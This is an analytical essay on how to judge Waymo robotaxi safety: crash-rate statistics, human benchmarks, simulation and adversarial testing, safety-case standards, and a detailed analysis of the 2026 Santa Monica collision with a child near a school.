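The school-bus case partly supports the optimistic view that a company monitoring its fleet can find faults and correct them in every car at once. Waymo found the cause within weeks and updated the software in every car. Human drivers, such as the five others who passed the bus in Austin, cannot be corrected this way. But people outside the company found some of the problems. A television report prompted NHTSA's investigation, and the Austin school district compiled its own list of violations.

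On the pessimistic reading, each patch works in the scenes that engineers have studied but does little in slightly different ones. The closed lanes are the best evidence. Waymo's June filing lists 13 incidents over 38 days in April and May, and its November filing lists 11 over 40 days after the remedy. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for the two periods, and it restricted freeway driving during part of the first. But if the June remedy had cut the rate per mile to a tenth, the cars would have needed to drive more than eight times as far on freeways in the second period to produce 11 incidents. That is hard to believe, because freeway service returned gradually over the summer, so the remedy probably did much less than Waymo had hoped.

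Updates can also add faults, as the August 2025 release did. Suppose each release removes a fraction $e$ of the incidents that remain and introduces new faults that cause $b$ incidents per million miles. The incident rate $r$ then changes according to

$$r_{\text{new}} = (1 - e)\,r_{\text{old}} + b,$$

and it settles at $b/e$. If the rate starts at 1 per million miles, $e$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.1, the rate falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and levels off at 0.2. If $e$ is only 0.1, the rate stays at 1 however many releases the company makes. In both cases, the company can truthfully report that it fixes faults with every release.

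Judging whether the fix worked requires counting how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met, as well as how many they illegally passed. Suppose they illegally passed 20 before the fix and 25 after it. If they met 10,000 stopped buses before and 100,000 after, the failure rate fell from 1 in 500 to 1 in 4,000, and the fix worked well. If they met only 12,000 after, the rate was 1 in 480, and the fix did nothing. Most of the incidents came after the fix in both cases, so NHTSA's statement that the majority did doesn't show whether the fix worked.

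The failures also need to be sorted by cause. If the cars no longer drive off to make way for a bus, but sometimes pass one because an agent gave a wrong answer, then the patch worked and a different fault remains. If the same cause keeps returning in streets or cities that the engineers did not study, the patch was too narrow. Waymo could test for this before release by withholding some recorded incidents from the engineers who write the fix, then running the new software on those incidents. It would also need to compare the rate of other errors before and after each release to see what the update made worse.

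Waymo's logs can't supply all of these counts, because a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane may not log an encounter with one. Stop-arm cameras and road agencies' lane-closure schedules would provide independent records to check the logs against.

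## How many miles prove a car safe

Stop-arm cameras can help show whether Waymo fixed one fault. To compare a whole fleet with human drivers, researchers usually count crashes per mile. Minor crashes are common enough to allow a comparison quickly, but fatal ones are so rare that a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before researchers can reliably compare its rate with that of human drivers.

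### No deaths in 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has $F$ deaths per mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$, which is almost exactly $e^{-Fn}$. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human one, the fleet has to cover a distance that cars with the human rate would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

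$$n = \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{F} = \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover the required miles. A fleet of 10,000 would take six weeks, according to *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016), but a regulator would first have to let 10,000 unproven cars onto the road.

A single death raises the requirement a lot, because cars as dangerous as human drivers are more likely to get through with "one death or none" than with none. If $m$ is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the fleet now has to drive until

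$$e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.05,$$

which gives $m = 4.74$, or 435 million miles. With two deaths it has to drive 578 million. A good fleet can easily have a death early on. Cars that are twice as safe as human drivers have only a 22% chance of completing the first 275 million miles without one.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer if its true death rate is 20% below the human one. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the distance is

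$$n = \lambda \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ billion miles.}$$

Over that distance, we would expect about 124 deaths with human drivers and about 99 with the fleet. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10, its square root, through chance, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect. Over 1 billion miles, the expected counts are 11 and 9, which are too close to distinguish.

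Injuries and ordinary crashes happen far more often, so they need far fewer miles:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

For this reason companies measure the common outcomes first. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) used 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. It says this was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor events, and that larger differences take fewer miles to detect. But minor crashes may be a poor guide to deadly ones. A car that avoids scrapes in car parks could still fail to brake for a pedestrian at 45 mph.

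### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below were calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
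|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for error in the human crash rate, so the real uncertainty is wider. Waymo's record is strong for crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. It is also good for crashes that cause serious injuries, although one more of these would have raised the count by a third.

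The figures for single cities are sometimes much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to test for a difference. The serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that category were fatal. The category excludes any crash whose police report Waymo could not get in time. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles their test requires.

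This could change fairly soon. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the company is adding about 200 million a year. At that pace it would reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027. If its cars have 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, there is an 87% chance that they would reach that distance with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that their death rate is lower. If their rate is only 20% lower, showing it would take more than 50 years. These dates are rough, because the national death rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's cars have driven little or not at all.

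The methods behind the comparison have been peer reviewed. The newest journal paper that Waymo lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and reports statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes.

### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo calculates this from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways.

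It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because counting crashes would make its own cars look worse than they are. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

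The next step is to adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles in the city centre and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. They average three crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving in the centre, human drivers with the same mix of streets would crash five times per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 3.5 would therefore crash more often than the city average but 30% less often than human drivers on the same streets. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing each city into small areas. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

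The last step allows for crashes that drivers never report. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. This step is the easiest to challenge, because the estimate is national and reporting habits vary from city to city. Even without the correction, though, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. Waymo applies no such correction to crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

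### Does the comparison favour Waymo?

Federal rules have required robotaxi companies to report contact too slight for a human driver to call the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of these reports with police records would be very unfair to Waymo, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

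Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its totals include many in which another driver ran into its car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering every company that files federal reports, looked at the more serious rear-end crashes. Driverless cars were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two counts are equal by definition.

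Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes, which gives some support to the criticism that robotaxis get hit because they brake unexpectedly. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. For collisions at junctions, the reduction was 96%. Jang argues that the data show no sign of a braking problem, because robotaxis were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes, no more often than human-driven cars at 65%. This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when another vehicle hits it. But even if unexpected braking caused some of the 88 crashes, the total is about half what human drivers would have had.

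Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police databases would not list an untouched car as a crashed vehicle either. That makes the comparison with human drivers consistent, but if a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't appear in Waymo's record.

Robotaxis also often drive empty, so some of their crashes have no passenger to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. In the crashes that Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66% of the human ones. Excluding empty robotaxis raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Injury counts alone could therefore make robotaxis look safer than they are. Airbag deployments provide a further check, because Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board.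 Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, who are outside the car, fell by 93%.

If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, its injury crash rate per mile spent carrying passengers is double the published rate. The reduction in injury crashes compared with a private car would then be 64% instead of 82%. Human taxi drivers also drive empty between fares, so this correction would be wrong for a comparison with taxis.

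### The average driver as a standard

Human crash rates include crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or texting. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If we exclude those crashes and assume that drunk drivers account for few of the total miles driven, the human death rate falls to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive 466 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to show that it beats the human rate.

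Waymo agrees that sober drivers would be a valuable comparison but says nobody has good figures for how far they drive. It uses a model of an attentive driver to study individual crashes, but that model can't produce a crash rate. The objection doesn't change the conclusion for injuries, because even if excluding the worst driving removed half of all human injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than the human rate.

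The right standard depends on the question. A passenger who would otherwise have driven home sober should compare the robotaxi with a sober driver. A city deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries should compare them with all its current drivers, including drunk ones. Fitzgerald (2026), writing for the transport site Streetsblog, thinks matching human drivers is much too low a bar and would rather see the money go to public transport. The article cites the researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. That is a good argument about what cities should fund, but it doesn't show that Waymo's crash figures are wrong.

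Human-driven cars are also older on average than Waymo's, and newer cars have better safety equipment. Insurance claims are one way to test how much this matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring robotaxis, summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of the latest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

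Claims also don't depend on anybody calling the police, and a third-party liability claim is made against the party said to be responsible, so a Waymo hit from behind at a red light would seldom count against Waymo. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it isn't independent, and Waymo describes it as under peer review. An earlier version, published in a journal, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims and no injury claims.

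### A check from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had happened. They then judged from each report whether a reasonable person would have told the police. A deployed airbag was always enough, but a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene was not. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard.

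Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 1.3 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% through chance alone. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction the company reports, so it is hard to argue that Waymo got its result by choosing a convenient method.

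The results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because it covers only about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have roughly two such crashes. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, but Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes there, so the weaker result must come mostly from minor crashes, the earlier period, or how people report crashes. For example, if San Franciscans report unusually few minor crashes to the police, human drivers there would look safer than they are.

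IIHS also relied on Waymo for its mileage, and companies write the descriptions in the crash reports. Jang had a language model read those descriptions and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only seven. Jang attributes the disagreement to the way the operators frame events. The same framing could mislead a human reader, although it would affect judgements about who hit whom more than injury counts.

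I find the case for fewer injuries convincing. The human benchmark would have to be 5.6 times the true rate to cancel an 82% reduction, and none of these objections implies an error close to that size. The conclusion holds for the streets where Waymo has driven. Quartz notes that these are all pre-mapped urban roads, and none of the cities has much snow.

### What other companies publish

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. IIHS says Waymo is the only one that volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Amazon's Zoox, but they could not calculate crash rates without the companies' mileage.

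Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used figures reported to California's regulators to compare robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco. Uber drivers are arguably a fairer benchmark than all drivers, since they do the same job on the same streets. Chen and Shladover found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million.

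Jang's method needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crashes rather than their frequency. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. However, a safe fleet and a dangerous one could have the same mix. Most of the data is from Waymo. Without Waymo's data, the ratio of robotaxis striking other cars from behind to being struck from behind could be anywhere from zero to 0.45.

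Even sorting the reports by company requires care. In the driver field, Waymo enters "None" for a driverless car, while Cruise entered "Remote". A search for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company.

Tesla's claim of 40% fewer collisions in Australia and New Zealand is for supervised driving, so it says little about a robotaxi.

### Miles per disengagement

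Before companies had driverless fleets, people often ranked them by miles per disengagement. A disengagement happens when the automation hands over control or the safety driver takes it. Google, where Waymo began, filed a disengagement report with California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2015.

A company can increase its average miles per disengagement without changing its software. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 20,000 miles on quiet roads and one every 1,000 miles downtown. If it splits 100,000 miles evenly between the two, it has about 52 disengagements, or one every 1,900 miles. If the company does 90% of the testing on quiet roads instead, the same car averages one every 6,900 miles.

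Telling safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in would also raise the number, but it would make testing more dangerous. A safety driver who isn't looking at the road can have the best score, because they notice few reasons to take over. Uber's driver in Tempe, for example, was watching a television show. The measure also counts a takeover to avoid a child the same as one for a badly parked van.

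Disengagements are more useful as material for study. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers simulate what the car would have done if nobody had intervened, and whether it would have crashed. The resulting count of likely crashes is much closer to what matters, although it depends on how well the simulation predicts other people's reactions.

Crash reports are harder to improve by changing the route or the instructions to drivers. Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage of any amount. These reports still need to be read alongside the number of miles driven, and a fleet that moves to easier streets will still have fewer crashes.

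### A good average with a bad fault in it

A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still fail regularly in one rare situation. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would have 134 such crashes a year. Suppose it meets a stopped school bus every 2,000 miles, or 100,000 times a year, and illegally passes one in 100. If human drivers illegally pass one in 1,000, the fleet is ten times worse at this task. If one in 1,000 of the fleet's illegal passes injures a child, the fault adds one injury crash a year. The total rises from 134 to 135, compared with 754 for human drivers over the same distance, so the reduction is still 82%.

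Some of Waymo's best-known failures could not worsen its published averages. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it excludes the cars that entered closed freeway lanes. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody adds miles to the record but no crash. The death of KitKat, a cat, isn't counted either, because the injury figures cover only people.

Waymo wrote in September that its data was "unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The number is an estimate with a margin of error, so "at least" is too strong, but the benefit is real and large. That benefit does not excuse the cars' passing school buses, because Waymo could fix that fault and keep the benefit.

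An average over several years also mixes many versions of the software. The release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses was in use for about two months in 2025, when the fleet drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 16 million in all. At Waymo's usual rate, the expected number of serious-injury crashes over that distance is 0.18. If the release had made such crashes ten times as common, the expected number would have been 1.8, still leaving a 17% chance of seeing none before the next update.

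## Testing for events that have not happened yet

The software release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses covered about 16 million miles before Waymo replaced it. If some emergency comes up once every 100 million miles, there is about a 15% chance that it comes up at all in that distance. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 100 such emergencies, the car has to handle about 300 in a row without failing, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. That would take about 30 billion miles, or 150 years for a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year.

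A simulator can run 300 versions of the same emergency in an afternoon, so developers test rare events mostly in simulation and on closed courses. The hard part is choosing the right events and making them realistic.

### A catalogue of other people's mistakes

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), all at Waymo, describe one such programme in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. It tests how the car responds when another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light.

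The engineers start by listing combinations of road user, starting and ending position, manoeuvre, traffic signal and road layout. They cross out those that can't occur in the operational design domain or can't lead to a collision, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They compare the rest with police crash records and video of ordinary drivers' crashes and near misses, and they add complications such as slopes, low sun and hidden objects. When a test car encounters a conflict that isn't on the list, the engineers add it.

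Nobody can test every combination of features, since ten features with five possible values each give nearly 10 million combinations. Waymo picks representative examples from each group of similar conflicts. It concentrates on those that are neither trivial nor impossible, because any driver gets the same result in trivial or impossible conflicts.

To pass, the car has to do at least as well as a computer model of an attentive human driver at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries. It has to do so within each group of scenarios, so that good results with other cars can't hide bad results with cyclists. A group's total can still hide a failure in one scenario.

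The catalogue leaves out sensor failures and any second crash that the car's own braking or swerving causes. It also covers only other people's mistakes, so it would not have caught the cars that drove past school buses. Waymo relies on other methods for these cases, including hazard analysis and simulations based on ordinary driving.

### Test tracks, replays and reconstructed crashes

In 2022, most of the catalogue's scenarios began as recordings made on a closed track. Drivers staged a conflict at a safe distance, or used a mannequin where a person would have been in danger, while the car's sensors recorded everything. Engineers could then turn the conflict into a near-collision by changing speeds or positions in the recording, and test new software on it. They did the same with recordings from public roads. If a scene was too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as one with a light-rail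 train, they generated the sensor data from scratch. To check the simulator, they ran the same software on the track and compared the outcomes.

A recording preserves the noise of real sensors, which matters when a fraction of a second decides the outcome. But the other road users in it don't react to the software being tested, as in the NAVSIM benchmark. If the new software brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the engineers need a model of how the driver behind would have reacted, and that model can be wrong.

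Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is almost guaranteed, because software that obeys red lights and cannot be drunk won't initiate most of these crashes.

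They then looked at 16 cases in which the software still had to brake or swerve urgently. The software avoided 12 of the crashes, and the model of an attentive human driver avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the human model. The two-crash difference is small, and Waymo built the software, the simulation and the human model.

Records of fatal crashes by human drivers show how people fail. They would not include a failure like that of the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg, which detected her for five seconds but discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her.

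### Searching for a crash

In an adversarial search, a program controls the other road users and looks for behaviour that makes the car crash. Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van, and the program can vary when she starts to run, how fast and in which direction. After each trial, the program measures how close the car came to her, then tries changes that narrow the gap. If one combination in 100,000 leads to a crash, random sampling needs about 100,000 trials to find it. A search guided by near misses may need far fewer.

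Such a program can game its own objective. If it only has to produce a collision, it can throw the child under the wheels from a metre away, which no driver could avoid. Engineers therefore make it look for the most plausible crash. If $p(x)$ is the probability that real pedestrians would behave as they do in scenario $x$, the program solves

$$\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{subject to the car crashing in } x.$$

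The estimate of $p(x)$ is least reliable for rare behaviour, because few recordings of it exist. A crash found this way proves that a weakness exists, but gives little evidence of how often it would matter.

### Elephants and tornadoes

A world model is a network that generates what the sensors would record next, given a scene and the car's actions. In February 2026 Waymo announced one built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It produces camera images with matching lidar data, and engineers can change a scene by describing the change in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant.

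The public evidence that these simulated rare events are realistic is mainly the videos themselves. A video that convinces a person can still mislead the software, which also reacts to lidar patterns that no viewer would notice. A better test would be to recreate real events that were not in the model's training data, and check that the software makes the same decisions in simulation as it did on the road. Waymo can do that for a mannequin on a test track, but it presumably has no recordings of its cars meeting elephants, so the lidar returns from a generated elephant are extrapolated from other objects.

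Simulated tests could miss a problem like the one Volvo had with kangaroos. If a world model had learned how large animals move mainly from moose, its kangaroos might glide along the ground instead of hopping, and a car that judged distance from an animal's feet would pass the test. Engineers can learn from a collision with a generated kangaroo, but avoiding one doesn't show that the car would avoid a real kangaroo.

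### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with systems that do something dangerous although no part has broken. It sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. Cases from Waymo's record, with two invented ones, fill the four boxes like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
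| Known | A pedestrian on a marked crossing in daylight | Closed freeway lanes, once Waymo knew that its cars were entering them |
| Unknown | A street parade that the car would handle well, though nobody has checked | School buses, before anyone noticed that the new release drove past them |

Developers try to empty the right-hand column. They test and drive the cars to find unknown hazards, then make the known ones safe by redesigning the system or narrowing its operational design domain. Kusano and colleagues' catalogue deals mostly with known hazards.

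Nobody can list the unknown hazards, but a standard statistical estimate gives an idea of how often they will turn up. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is roughly

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{all surprises seen}}.$$

If a fleet has logged 1,000 surprises, and 80 of them are of a kind seen only once, about 8% of the next surprises will be of a new kind. If that figure keeps falling as the fleet drives, it suggests that the fleet is running out of new kinds of surprise. The estimate counts only the surprises that somebody noticed. It also assumes that the streets stay the same, so a move to a new city or onto freeways makes it useless for a while.

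### A safety case for a cat

To justify letting the car drive, a company can combine this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should address. Philip Koopman wrote much of the original draft. The standard sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. The company makes its own claims and supports them, and an independent assessor looks for gaps in the argument. After launch, the company has to keep checking that its claims still hold.

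The main claim of a short safety case for animals might be that, on city streets at up to 30 mph, the car avoids hitting animals the size of a cat or larger whenever it can do so without adding risk to people. Five smaller claims would support it.

1. The sensors detect such an animal at 30 metres, by day and by night. The evidence is track tests with dummies of different sizes and colours.
2. The software remembers an animal that goes out of sight, including one under the car. The evidence is staged tests and a replay of KitKat's death.
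3. The planner brakes for the animal as hard as the traffic behind allows. The evidence is simulation with other vehicles that react.
4. The animals and movements in these tests represent those on the company's streets. The evidence is recordings from the fleet.
5. The company finds out when a car hits an animal, and reviews the argument each time. The evidence is its collision logs.

The fourth claim is the weakest. The fleet's recordings contain labelled animals only where the software or a reviewer noticed them, so a detector that misses grey kittens at night will produce records with few grey kittens. Engineers would then design tests around the animals that the car already detects. Independent records, such as a city's collections of dead animals or video from shop cameras, would supply some of the missing cases. The fifth claim has a similar problem, because a car may not register a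 light impact.

Tesla's evening curfew in Austin fits the same kind of argument. If the first claim fails after 11 p.m., the company can limit the main claim to the hours before then.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the fullest account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the oncoming lane, on the side away from the Waymo, and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead.

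The Waymo braked from 17 mph but still hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane while a remote assistance agent called the emergency services. The agent later directed it to the kerb. This was a much better response than in the Cruise crash in San Francisco, where the car pulled over by itself with a woman underneath.

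Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. Using its own model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The NTSB's report doesn't give an impact speed, so for now the 6 mph figure comes only from Waymo.

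### How Waymo models an attentive driver

The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and Waymo also uses it to set the pass mark for its catalogue. It represents a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. No such driver exists, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge, since everyone sometimes checks a mirror or adjusts the heating.

Waymo first estimates how long this driver takes to respond. A fixed reaction time would be too crude, because people respond faster to sudden events than to gradual ones. The model starts its clock when the other road user first does something surprising, and measures the time until the danger is plain, which it calls the ramp-up time $r$. The response time is then

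$$T = a + b\,r,$$

where Waymo fits $a$ and $b$ to recordings of human drivers who were watching the road. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 seconds and $b$ is 0.6. If a car takes a full second to drift visibly out of its lane, the modelled driver responds after 1.1 seconds. If a child appears within 0.2 seconds, he responds after 0.62. Lowering $a$ gives a quicker driver, and Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

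The modelled driver then brakes. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 survey, explains that the braking builds up at a steady rate to a fixed maximum. The simulation also tries swerving left and right, and keeps whichever of the three responses turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the result, so in this respect the model is better than any human.

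The speeds that Waymo published allow a rough estimate of how much sooner its car braked than the modelled human. If both brake at 6 metres per second squared, the Waymo needs 4.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the human needs 1.5 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.7-metre difference in about 0.35 seconds, so the comparison between 6 mph and 14 mph depends on the Waymo having started to brake about that much earlier.

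That margin is small, given that someone has to choose when to start measuring the model's response time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic often has no clear starting moment, and Kusano and colleagues say that some scenarios need expert judgement. The measurement might start when the girl's head appeared beside the Suburban, or when her body did. Starting it a third of a second earlier would remove the Waymo's advantage. The company's post gives neither the starting moment nor the response time, so outsiders can't check the choice.

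### A slower approach

Koopman's more basic objection is that the modelled human takes over only when the conflict begins, and starts at whatever speed the Waymo was doing. Scanlon and colleagues say openly that they designed the model this way, to measure emergency reactions separately from the caution that prevents emergencies. If Waymo used the model in the same way here, the modelled human also passed the school queue at 17 mph, and would have passed it at 25 mph if the Waymo had been going that fast.

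In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful driver who slows down because a child might appear. He doesn't consider it exotic for a child to step out between cars at drop-off time. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also reports his argument that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

The speeds support him, since going about 1 mph slower could have prevented the crash. Braking with the same force over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever speed it starts from. The Waymo braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square of its speed by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. A car that braked equally hard from the same place at any speed below $\sqrt{253}$, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped before it reached her.

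A slower approach also makes up for slower reactions. If the modelled human needs one second to respond, he still hits her at about 9 mph when approaching at 15 mph, but he stops half a metre short from 13 mph and three metres short from 10 mph. These estimates assume she was standing still. She came from the car's left and had nearly crossed in front of it when it hit her, so a slower car would also have given her more time to get clear.

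Waymo has a reasonable defence. The NTSB later found that the limit at that spot was 25 mph, so the Waymo was well below it, unlike the robot Koopman contrasts with the careful driver, which "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that many human drivers break the limit in school zones and that a faster car would have hurt the child more. Police also said she crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

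A 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before the crash site, which weakens the defence that the Waymo was under the 25 mph limit. At 17 mph, it would have left that zone about a second before it braked. The published reports don't give its speed inside the zone.

A planner could allow for hidden children by keeping its stopping distance shorter than the distance $d$ to the nearest place where one might step out:

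$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop before a gap 6 metres ahead only if it is travelling at 6 metres per second (13 mph) or less. If it slowed to this speed for every parked van, it would drive slowly through the whole city, and the drivers behind would start to overtake it. Near a school at drop-off time, children are likely enough to appear that slowing down is justified, and it delays the car by only a few seconds.

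On this evidence, Waymo is probably right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, but Koopman is right that this doesn't make the crash unavoidable. The software detected the girl and braked as it should have. If there was a fault, it was a missing rule about school queues, or a planner that set too small a penalty for passing one at 17 mph.

### What investigators are asking

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) covers whether the car was appropriately cautious, given the time of day and the children nearby, a question close to Koopman's. The agency is also examining how Waymo's software is meant to behave in school zones, whether it obeys speed limits there and what it does after an impact.

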